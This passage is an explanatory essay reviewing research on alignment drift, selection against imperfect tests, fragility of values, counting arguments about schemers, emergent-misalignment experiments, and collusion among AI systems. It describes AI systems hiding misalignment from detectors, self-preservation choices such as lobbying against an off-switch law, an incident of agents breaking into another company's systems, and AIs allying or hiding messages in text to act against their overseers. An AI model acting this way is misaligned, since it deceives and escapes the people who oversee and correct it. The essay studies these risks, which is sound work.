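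Clymer and colleagues found the same sensitivity. In their first run, many agents had drift probabilities close to zero. When they changed the starting distribution, the expected drift time rose more slowly, and more misalignment became undetectable before the decline levelled off. They concluded that drift could be too slow to matter or very fast, depending on how easily developers can find systems that rarely drift. The slow logarithmic decline also requires agents to inherit a stable tendency to drift. If each round of fine-tuning gave an agent a new tendency, selection could not accumulate slow drifters.

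The second simulation replaced the population with a single model described by four numbers: its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a detector that measured its alignment. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusted all four numbers in small steps to improve a score. The score rose with the model's capability and with the detector's reading, which could not exceed 1. Occasionally, the score also penalised alignment, to represent pressure in the wrong direction.

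During training, the detector increasingly overstated the model's alignment, for two reasons. First, its reading was noisy and had an upper limit, so biasing the detector upward kept the score near that limit even when noise lowered the reading. Second, whenever the detector registered misalignment, training raised the score both by making the model more aligned and by biasing the detector further upward. Small pushes towards misalignment then built up without lowering the score, and alignment eventually fell to zero. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a high enough penalty kept the model aligned.

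This result requires that training can change the detector. Training could change a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, because it alters that activity. An auditor with separate repayment records is much harder to corrupt this way, although the records may omit the errors that matter. Distorting the activity that the detector relies on might also make the model less capable, which would provide the penalty that Clymer and colleagues had to add by hand.

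They guessed that the hypothesis was either inaccurate or unproblematic. They noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model not trained to be harmless or honest, still produced mostly benign reasoning. Their own small fine-tuning test gave mixed results.

### When tests measure the wrong thing

In the filter examples, developers knew what they wanted but overlooked some failures. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when a test score and real value are only partly correlated.

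Each model in Eicher's simulation holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the two numbers follow a standard bell-shaped joint distribution with correlation ρ, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Here ρ measures the quality of the test, not how similar two systems' errors are.

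With ρ at 0, the average share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to 35% over 50 runs, and the models' final true value was close to zero. With ρ at 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. In the series that varied selection strength, selecting more strongly on the score made the population settle faster, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. In these runs, developers would have gained more from a better test than from stricter use of the existing one.

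Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. The 32% counts every belief with a positive test signal and a negative value. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster, whose average value was only just above zero, already met that definition before selection began, so selection accounts for only part of the apparent threefold rise. When the deceptive cluster supplied half of the initial beliefs, the final share was 55%.

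These runs had no mutation, so copies never gained new beliefs, and Eicher attributes much of the change to drift. An inbred population settles on one set of beliefs, which may be good or bad. Once Eicher allowed random mutations, selection could act on new beliefs. In a series of runs with increasingly strong selection, test scores rose much higher than without mutation, while true value fell slightly.

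Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered true value. Improving the correlation between the test and true value reduced deception but also lowered the models' scores. Only combining both measures with mutation raised true value and reduced deception without lowering scores. Eicher did not try the measures in pairs, so the simulation does not show whether all three were necessary.

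The main assumption behind these results is that a belief's true value affects copying only through the test. If customers abandoned models that harmed them, models with harmful beliefs would be copied less, and selection would act against those beliefs. This effect would be weakest for harms that customers notice late or that fall on other people.

### When shared failures favour helpful systems

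Under different assumptions, selection can move separate lineages towards the intended values. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from the fact that instances of one lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so they can fail together. If people then restore the helpful instances first, helping people makes a lineage more likely to recover from a shared failure.

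The principle comes from evolutionary models of shared risk. Suppose each generation of a lineage faces one of two equally likely states, shared by all its members. An individual that chooses action A leaves 3 offspring in the first state and none in the second. One that chooses B leaves 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Both actions average 1.5 offspring, but a lineage in which everyone chooses A dies out the first time the second state occurs. If everyone chooses B, the lineage stays the same size in the first state and doubles in the second, so its long-run growth factor is √(1 × 2), or about 1.41 per generation.

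If a quarter of the lineage chooses A, it grows by a factor of ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5 in the first state and ¾ × 2 = 1.5 in the second. The all-B lineage's long-run growth factor is about 1.41 per generation, so after 100 generations the mixed lineage is about 360 times as large. Selection thus favours a mixture even though neither action is better on average.

In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned instances spend a fraction *c* of their resources on helping people, while self-directed ones spend everything on making more copies. In each generation, a shock stops every instance with probability *p*. If only people can restore instances, and they restore only aligned ones, a lineage with no aligned instances would disappear at the first shock. Under these conditions, a lineage grows fastest when its aligned share is *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if shocks occur in 5% of generations and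 aligned instances spend 10% of their resources on helping, the best aligned share is half.

The incentive weakens if the lineage can restore itself or if people often restore the wrong instances. With the same 5% and 10%, helping stops being worthwhile once the lineage's own repair capacity exceeds about 53% of what people can provide. If the lineage has no repair capacity, people must restore the right instances at least 74% of the time for helping to be worthwhile.

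All of this assumes that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, so some can help while others copy themselves. Lo and Zhao also analysed the case where all instances in a generation take the same action. The lineage then cannot maintain a mixture, so selection favours full alignment or none. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with people restoring only the aligned instances.

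| Lineage's own repair capacity, relative to people's | Aligned share favoured if instances act independently | Aligned share favoured if they act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 100% |
| 30% | 22% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

When instances act together, alignment disappears once the lineage's repair capacity reaches about 16% of people's, compared with 53% when they act independently. If the lineage has no repair capacity, people must direct their help correctly at least 88% of the time to sustain alignment among coordinated instances, compared with 74% for independent ones. Coordination therefore makes alignment harder to sustain, although it produces more alignment while these conditions hold. Instances of one model may be closer to the coordinated case than to the independent one, because they share parameters and can respond to a situation in the same way.

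Even with independent action, selection may favour too little alignment. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, and the aligned share was large enough for human survival in only 2.4% of them. That isn't an estimate of the real chance of survival, because nobody knows how often such shocks would occur. Regular rewards for helpful behaviour improved the result considerably, and if they made up for what systems lost by helping, full alignment could be best even when shocks were rare. But people have to keep working to identify helpful systems, and those who don't still share in the benefits.

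In a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the same principle to agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual chance of success, 80%, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although each copy then has only a 68% chance of success.

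Agents in this model can learn the right mixture from experience with people, but later training that rewards only the task can undo it. Reversing longer experience takes proportionally more task-only training. Brennan and colleagues stress that selection produces alignment only if the environment rewards appropriate conduct. If many developers train in environments that reward only task completion, their separate lineages will all move away from following rules.

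### When helping people slows a lineage's growth

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removed human control over copying and asked whether agents could keep one another aligned. The paper was partly a response to the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

In Chassang's simulation, a language model ran 100 farms for 100 rounds. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, and a barley farm had to trade with a hops farm before either could make beer. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms closed. New farms replaced them and inherited written principles from existing farms, in proportion to how much each existing farm had invested. Every farm also revised its principles after each round.

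Chassang tried three sets of initial principles. The first required farms to give humans at least half their beer. The second added a rule against trading with farms that did not commit to giving at least 40%. The third also required trading partners to be selective about their own partners.

| Initial principles | Average share given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
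| Give | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Give, and refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse unselective partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline, but in the last 20 rounds farms gave only about 6% of their beer to humans under all three sets of principles. Humans got a larger share under the strictest rule, but the total was smaller because farms turned down many productive trades. Few farms became openly selfish. More often, a farm's principles became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes on growth and seeds.

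Farms that gave less could expand faster, and the revisions, which were meant to improve productivity, tended to displace commitments to humans. In terms of Price's equation, selection and changes during copying both lowered the average. Comparing initial principles does not separate the two effects. Chassang also set the rates of replacement and rewriting high to save computing costs, so the 100 rounds are little evidence of how fast real systems would change.

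A simple model explains why the strictest farms' principles can persist despite an occasional selfish farm but not a steady supply of them. In the model, strict farms give away half their beer and never trade with selfish farms, so they grow faster than selfish farms only while selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. If repeated rewriting happens to push the selfish share past a third, selection increases it further. A chance shift the other way is much less likely, because strict farms starting as a small minority would have to reach two thirds of the population before selection favored them.

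Chassang therefore tried more pragmatic principles, under which farms give to humans and refuse to trade with others only when enough farms follow the same principles. These principles kept alignment higher and lasted longer than the other three sets. However, they require farms to read one another's principles accurately before trading, and pragmatic farms give humans nothing when they are in the minority.

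## Whether moving away from a narrow target is dangerous in itself

Random changes can move every AI system in a population further from the target, the values people intended, while the population's average stays the same. The harm depends on how quickly outcomes worsen with distance from the target. Some writers on AI risk believe the target is narrow, meaning that only a small range of values leads to good outcomes and almost all others lead to disaster. If they are right, systems that err in different directions and act separately could be about as dangerous as systems that all err in the same direction.

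### Why some expect small errors to be ruinous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the classic case for this danger in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. The essay gives examples of minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind with no aversion to boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Another might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had really done so. A third might care about everything except conscious experience, and so make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. Yudkowsky thought that several different omissions would each destroy all value, but not that every omission would.

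Yudkowsky also did not expect competition to restore the missing values. He argued that any efficient system will explore a little to find the best option, but that most would then keep repeating the best one they had found. In his view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of how people evolved.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed the reasoning in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). In his version, the danger comes from extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong goal. The right goal and the slightly wrong one may rank the options people normally consider similarly, but a very capable system searches a much larger space, where the rankings can diverge. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal may then be no better, by the right one, than an option picked at random.

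For example, suppose a system chooses the plan with the highest score. The plans' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plan's score usually equals its true value, but one plan in a thousand has a loophole that adds a random bonus of 100 to 1,000 to the score. A system that considers 10 plans has a 99% chance of finding no loopholes, in which case it picks the best plan, whose true value averages 0.91. A system that considers 10,000 plans will find about ten loopholes and choose the plan with the largest bonus. That plan's true value averages 0.5, the same as a random plan's.

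The result depends on the size of the errors. If no score were wrong by more than 0.1, the chosen plan would be within 0.2 of the best one, however many plans the system considered. Carlsmith made a similar point in general terms, saying that the argument isn't airtight because its defenders still need to explain when and why the two goals diverge.

It also matters whether different systems share loopholes. If a second system's loopholes are independent of the first's, it will overrate the first system's chosen plan only one time in a thousand, so comparing the two systems' scores would usually expose the problem. A copy of the first system, however, would give the plan the same inflated score.

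Carlsmith noticed that this reasoning also applies to people. Some people sincerely endorse the values in Yudkowsky's examples and would be happy with endless repetition of a perfect experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Either most people's values would be ruinous by other people's standards, given enough power, or small differences in values are less dangerous than the argument implies. Carlsmith thought many people would do far better than a machine that only wanted paperclips.

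### Small differences and missing parts

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, started from the same observation, that people would probably still disagree somewhat after any amount of reflection, so "human values" is a region rather than a point. Leaving the future to an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other person. Grace added a larger region around it, containing values that are not human but that ordinary incentives can keep in line, as laws and wages do for most unpleasant people. Perfect alignment is therefore unnecessary, and anyone arguing that disaster will follow has to show that training will miss human values by more than the tolerable distance. Nobody knows how large that distance is.

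Grace also objected that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a value is set to zero, which implies little about smaller errors. A face drawn without a nose looks badly wrong, but a model trained on many photographs of faces rarely leaves out the nose and instead makes small errors across the whole face. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns values from large amounts of data seems more likely to get each of them slightly wrong. Grace made an exception for a system that learns to imitate the intended goal while secretly holding another, since the hidden goal could be almost anything.

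*On the fragility of values* similarly distinguishes removing a value from adding one. If a system pursues all human values plus something else, it still gains by satisfying the human ones, so the result can be good if those values have enough weight in the total.

Grace could not think of a slight difference in goals that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example. An agent earns a large reward, M, each time it reaches a final goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also wait at an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose the designers mistakenly reward it with M/20 for every moment it waits there. If it can reach the goal only once in every 1,000 moments, doing so earns an average of M/1,000 per moment. Waiting earns fifty times as much, so the agent never goes on to the goal,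 like someone who values money a little for its own sake and therefore never spends it.

The error of M/20 is small compared with M but huge compared with the average reward the agent could otherwise earn. Whether two goals are close therefore depends on how distance is measured, and a measure used to judge harm has to reflect how much each difference between the goals changes what happens.

### What random and shared deviations cost

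We can describe a system's values by n numbers and let the vector *d* list their differences from the intended ones. At the best possible point, no small change can improve matters, so the slope of value is zero in every direction. The loss from small deviations therefore depends on the curvature and is about ½*d*ᵀH*d*, where the matrix H measures how sharply value falls in each direction.

Now let *d* be the sum of a common shift *b* and a random part that averages zero, with the scatter given by a covariance matrix Σ. The cross terms average to zero, leaving

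expected loss per system = ½(*b*ᵀH*b* + tr HΣ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This extends the earlier rule for the loan agents' pass marks, that the average squared deviation is the square of the common shift plus the scatter.

Suppose there are 100 dimensions of value and H is the identity matrix, so that all dimensions matter equally and independently. A random deviation with a typical size of 0.1 in each dimension causes a loss of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, and so does a common shift of 0.1 in each dimension.

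| Deviation in each of 100 dimensions | Loss per system, acting separately | Loss after pooling 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, typical size 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Common shift of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pooling cuts the loss from the scattered systems by a factor of 100 but doesn't reduce the loss from the shifted ones. Scattered systems that act separately don't get this reduction. If the random deviations had a correlation of only 0.1 between systems, the averaging formula would give a pooled loss of about 0.055, eleven times the loss for independent systems.

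The formula partly supports Grace. Moving away from the target is harmful in itself, but small deviations do little harm because the loss depends on the square of the deviation. Cutting every deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.005, even for systems that act separately.

If some dimensions matter much more than others, the loss from a common shift becomes less predictable than the loss from scatter. Suppose 99 of the 100 dimensions don't matter and the last has a curvature of 100. Independent deviations still cause an average loss of 0.5, because that average depends only on the total curvature. A common shift of the same length, 1, causes no loss if it lies entirely in the unimportant dimensions and a loss of 50 if it lies entirely in the important one. Selection could therefore make a population much safer or much more dangerous than chance would, depending on the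 direction of the shift. Tests that cover the important dimensions would help to prevent the most harmful shifts.

All of this assumes that deviations are small and H is fixed. Extreme optimisation can violate both assumptions, because a more capable system can turn the same difference in goals into a larger difference in outcomes.

### Why most random changes near an optimum are harmful

A model from evolutionary biology shows how often a random change makes things worse. In 1930 Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and assumed that fitness falls with distance from a single best point. Suppose the organism is at distance *d* (now a single number) from that point, and a mutation moves it a distance *r* in a random direction.

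Part of this movement is directly towards or away from the best point, and the rest is sideways. Sideways movement always increases the distance, so the mutation helps only if it moves the organism more than *r*²/(2*d*) towards the best point. With n dimensions, however, a random movement typically has a component of only about *r*/√n in any particular direction. The required movement divided by the typical one is

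*x* = *r*√n / (2*d*).

*Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the share of mutations that help, for large *n*, as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*.

| Dimensions | Helpful share if *r* is 1% of the distance | Helpful share if *r* is 10% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 31% | about 3 in 10 million |

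Very small random changes to an organism are nearly as likely to help as to harm, but larger ones are almost always harmful when there are many dimensions. If the organism is already at the best point, any change is harmful. If human values also have many dimensions, random changes to a well-aligned system should nearly always move it away from the target.

Frequent harm need not be severe, though. With H again the identity matrix, each random change adds *r*²/2 to the expected loss, regardless of the number of dimensions. Starting from the best point, a hundred random changes of length 0.1 bring the expected loss to 0.5. A hundred changes of the same length in a single direction move the system ten times as far, because they don't partly cancel as random changes do, and bring the loss to 50 if the formula still holds at that distance. A lineage under directional selection can therefore become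 dangerous much sooner than one that drifts randomly, even if each round changes both by the same amount.

Fisher's model assumes a single best point and equal curvature in all directions, but it doesn't specify how fitness falls with distance from that point. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* describes a parameter, *k*, that controls this. With *k* = 2, fitness declines gradually, but with larger values the peak becomes a plateau with a steep drop at the edge. In the version that *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* gives, fitness at distance *d* is exp(−*d*ᵏ). At a distance of 0.5, this means a loss of 22% when *k* is 2, but only 0.1% when *k* is 10. At a distance of 1.5, the loss is 89% when *k* is 2 and nearly 100% when *k* is 10.

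Grace's tolerable region would look like a plateau of this kind, where small deviations are harmless. But it would be hard to tell from outcomes how close a system had come to the edge, because they barely change until the drop. With steps of 0.1, a population under steady selection covers a distance of 1 in 10 steps, while randomly changing systems take about 100. In many dimensions, independent systems that change randomly move in very different directions but cover similar distances, so most would reach the edge at about the same time, though at different points.

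### Goals that leave something out

Grace's reply applies to goals that include everything that matters but weigh it slightly wrongly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies goals that omit something that matters. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's score depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising the scored attributes without lowering others.

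One of their examples is a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system moves resources towards the scored attributes, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls. The score is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, for a total of 14.1. Anyone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the score was working well.

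Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the robot leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the score includes and however the robot improves it. First, the robot must keep improving the score as far as possible. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Third, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This third condition holds, for example, if each attribute has steadily diminishing returns that tend to zero, the attributes contribute separately to both value and cost, and raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount.

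In one example, a person values two attributes, each contributing 1 − e⁻ˢ to total value when its level is *s*. Both start at zero, and raising one by a unit requires lowering the other by a unit. If the robot's score includes only the first attribute, raising it by 0.1 units lowers total value by about 0.01, raising it by 1 unit lowers total value by about 1.1, and raising it by 5 units lowers total value by about 146. The goal is equally incomplete in all three cases, but the harm grows with how far the robot pursues it.

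In a population, it matters whether the systems omit the same thing. If 100 systems each left out a different one of 100 equally important attributes, the average of their scores would still give every attribute 99% of its proper weight. If they all left out the same attribute, the average would omit it too. In either case, a system acting on its own score would have an incentive to sacrifice whatever it omitted.

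Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to prevent the loss. The robot could keep all unscored attributes constant, although this is hard when nobody can list them. Or the person could keep updating the score to cover whichever attributes currently matter most. Updating works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may waste resources freely, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

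### Random behaviour and random goals

"Random misalignment" can mean that a system acts at random or that it competently pursues a random goal, and the second is far more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot will fall over and lie there. If a superintelligent robot instead maximises the output of an untrained network that assigns rewards to camera images, it will do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, which may look nothing like the world as people know it.

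Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines, the value of acting in ignorance and the lower value of optimising an unrelated goal. They proved that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour remains safe. Designers could prevent this by giving the agent a better goal, but they would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They could instead limit the agent's capability, and the right limit both prevents catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. A limit of this kind helped the system that considered only 10 plans.

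These results apply to goals defined only by outcomes, and not to goals defined by the actions themselves, such as imitating what a person would do. Grace also doubted that economic pressure would push developers as far as building thorough maximisers. If such systems tend to cause harm whenever their goal is slightly off, customers will prefer less single-minded ones, though perhaps still more single-minded than would be best for everyone else.

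Random changes to a trained network may also be less dangerous than random goals because they can damage its skills as well as its values. Drift is worrying when it changes a system's goals but leaves it just as capable.

### The argument from specificity

Fisher's geometry supports the idea behind the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that alignment is an unusual state and random changes tend to destroy it. Clymer and colleagues compared an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Fast molecules are concentrated in the pot, an unusual arrangement that random motion gradually undoes. Developers can counter the drift by selecting for apparent alignment, much as a burner keeps the pot warm, but any fixed test may become less effective as systems find ways around it.

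They then raised an objection to their own argument. Developers will notice and correct open misalignment, so drift matters most if it leads to misalignment that stays hidden. But a secretly misaligned system has to understand its tests, want to pass them and fool the detectors. This state is also unusual, so if random changes destroy unusual states, they should destroy this one too.

There is reason to expect more drift into hidden misalignment than out of it only if the two states differ in some way. Clymer and colleagues suggested the counting argument, that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Almost any long-term goal may give a system a reason to behave well during tests, but an aligned system must have quite a specific goal.

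Counting settings does give the answer if a change from one setting of the parameters to a neighbouring one is always exactly as likely as the reverse. In the long run, a system would then spend time in each region in proportion to the region's size. If there were ten times as many secretly misaligned settings as aligned ones, the system would be secretly misaligned for about 91% of the total time it spent in those two regions. Real training doesn't meet this assumption, because it strongly favours some settings over others.

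Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this the centre of their criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were answering Carlsmith's version of the argument, which says that training should be expected to select "schemers", systems that behave well in order to gain power later, because more goals fit that description. Belrose and Pope showed that the same reasoning falsely predicts that neural networks will almost always fail on new examples, because far more of the functions that fit a set of training examples fail on new ones than generalise.

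Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly every function that answers the 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong. Networks still learn to add, even though they are capable of failing in this way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. The settings of these networks were close to the ones that ordinary training found, but ordinary training still reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

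Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A later blog post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and one draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

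In the comments, one reader replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of counting them. The post's author answered that most DNA sequences that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce one without legs, but evolution produced legs easily. The author still allowed that counting gives some evidence, which weakens the further the count is from how training works. That seems right. The success of neural networks at generalising is also only partly reassuring. A method that fails on new problems is easier to correct than one that produces hidden misalignment, because the first kind of failure shows up in tests.

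The dispute also bears on whether separately trained systems would share their wrong goals. Strong preferences in the training process defeat the counting argument, but they are also why Hubinger expects similar errors across training runs. People who are optimistic about hitting the narrow target therefore have less reason to expect errors to cancel out.

### What happens when people fine-tune models

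Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether models become misaligned when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models, LLaMA-70B and gpt-4o-mini, and tested them in scenarios where obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one scenario, a company asked the model to help it lobby against a law requiring off-switches for advanced AI. The model could give an honest technical assessment or write misleading arguments that would protect its own freedom to operate.

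LLaMA-70B showed little drift. Misalignment in gpt-4o-mini first increased and then decreased, which doesn't fit a steady drift away from a narrow target. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and Clymer and colleagues could not explain why the two differed. They also noted that most known misalignment resembles characters from the training text or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than goals a model came upon by accident.

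Experiments on "emergent misalignment" support the same conclusion. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to coding about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none.

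Fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment. The model did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for a computer security class. If any sizeable change could disturb alignment, these models should have become misaligned too. The misalignment came from what the examples implied about the assistant, which supports the view that training pushed the model in a particular direction rather than moving it randomly away from a small target.

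In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for that direction inside models. They took the average difference in a fine-tuned model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers as a direction of misalignment. When they removed this direction from other models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, those models also gave far fewer misaligned answers. The activity has about 5,000 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. If each model had become misaligned in its own random direction, removing one model's direction would have done almost nothing to the others.

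All these models were derived from Qwen2.5-14B, so the experiment shows a shared direction only within one lineage. Models from different companies could have different directions. But researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models from several companies, and it may have a similar cause in many of them. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), traced much of the effect in GPT-4o to an internal feature that was most active on text by or about morally dubious characters. Most developers train their models on large text collections that contain such characters, so many kinds of bad examples could bring out a similar character in each model.

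The common direction also made the misalignment easier to repair. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. This would be surprising if alignment were a tiny target that training could find again only by luck.

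## Whether AI systems with different wrong goals oppose each other or combine

Two AI systems that are misaligned in different ways are usually misaligned with each other too. If one loan agent lends too freely and another is too strict, each makes decisions that are mistakes by the other's standards, so a bank could have each agent review the other's work. Scattered errors may therefore have an advantage over shared ones even when nobody averages them, because systems with different wrong goals have reasons to expose or obstruct one another that copies with the same wrong goal lack. However, the systems might gain more by working together against the people in charge.

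### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a 2022 online essay that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions that designers control. Many researchers had assumed that if people used one superintelligent system (one far more capable than any person) to check another, the two would collude to deceive them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement of Drexler's argument, lists six of the conditions.

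| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The others can carry on | The scheme fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different, sometimes opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

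Drexler argued that sensible engineering would produce most of the right-hand column anyway. Several systems would compete to propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised systems would then carry it out in small steps while others monitored them. A model that answers each question with no memory of earlier ones also cannot build trust with a partner.

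Drexler claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so the failure of other arrangements does not refute his argument. One commenter objected that people choosing a research programme still need to know how likely it is to work, and thought that copies of one model would quite probably collude. Drexler accepted that copies need special care. For some purposes, designers should treat all the copies as a single source of information, with an effective number of one. They could also deny the copies a shared clock to stop them from synchronising their actions.

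Whether a larger population of AI systems is safer depends on how many of them a plot needs. Another commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough allies in a large one. Suppose each system would join a plot with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the plot needs all 20 systems in a population, the chance that they all join is about 3 in 100 billion. If it needs any 10 of the 20, the chance is about 5%, and if it needs any 10 out of 50, about 96%. Adding systems protects people only if a plot must include nearly all of them.

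### Why an alliance doesn't need shared goals

In a reply to the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that if 20 systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can make them betray one another. The systems' goals need not be similar, because there is usually some bargain that two systems both prefer over conflict unless their goals are exact opposites. Yudkowsky thinks the systems could reach such a bargain by predicting each other's reasoning, and that people could not join it because they cannot predict the systems well enough.

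One commenter argued that two systems whose goals each involve reshaping the universe are in a zero-sum contest. Another objected that people might shut both systems down. If the systems remove the people and then toss a coin for control, each has a 50% chance of fully achieving its goal, rather than no chance if people shut them down. The first commenter replied that people are a third player, and that one system might just as well ally with them against the other.

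The same commenter gave a reason to hope for better alliances. Suppose one system wants to preserve humanity but remove pleasure, while another wants to preserve humanity but increase pleasure. A natural compromise is to preserve humanity and leave pleasure alone. Bargaining would then have the same effect as pooling, because the opposite errors cancel and the shared goal remains. This works only if many of the systems care about people to begin with, and it would not correct an error they all shared, such as wanting to remove pleasure.

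Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, argued that AI systems wouldn't need unusual powers of prediction to ally against people. Rival colonial powers hated each other but still cooperated to exploit the peoples they colonised, which Ruthenis attributed to powerful parties being able to negotiate with each other faster and more often than with weaker ones. In his example, a tribe offers to help one of two rival colonisers against the other. Before the tribe and that coloniser meet again, the colonisers have met several times, used the offer as a bargaining chip and agreed on something better for both of them, even if they like and trust each other no more than they do the tribe.

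This argument partly supports Drexler's advice to limit communication, since systems that rarely exchange messages cannot bargain quickly. Ruthenis doubted that such limits would hold, because superintelligent systems could hide messages in the wording of ordinary text. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of current models coordinate without communicating and whether they protect one another.

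Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what people could do with systems too weak to collude. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could prevent others from building more dangerous ones soon afterwards. Drexler thought these weak systems could design strong defences in advance, so that later systems could achieve little, whatever they planned. The value of a non-colluding group therefore depends on how capable its members can become before collusion gets easy.

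### Different goals that call for the same means

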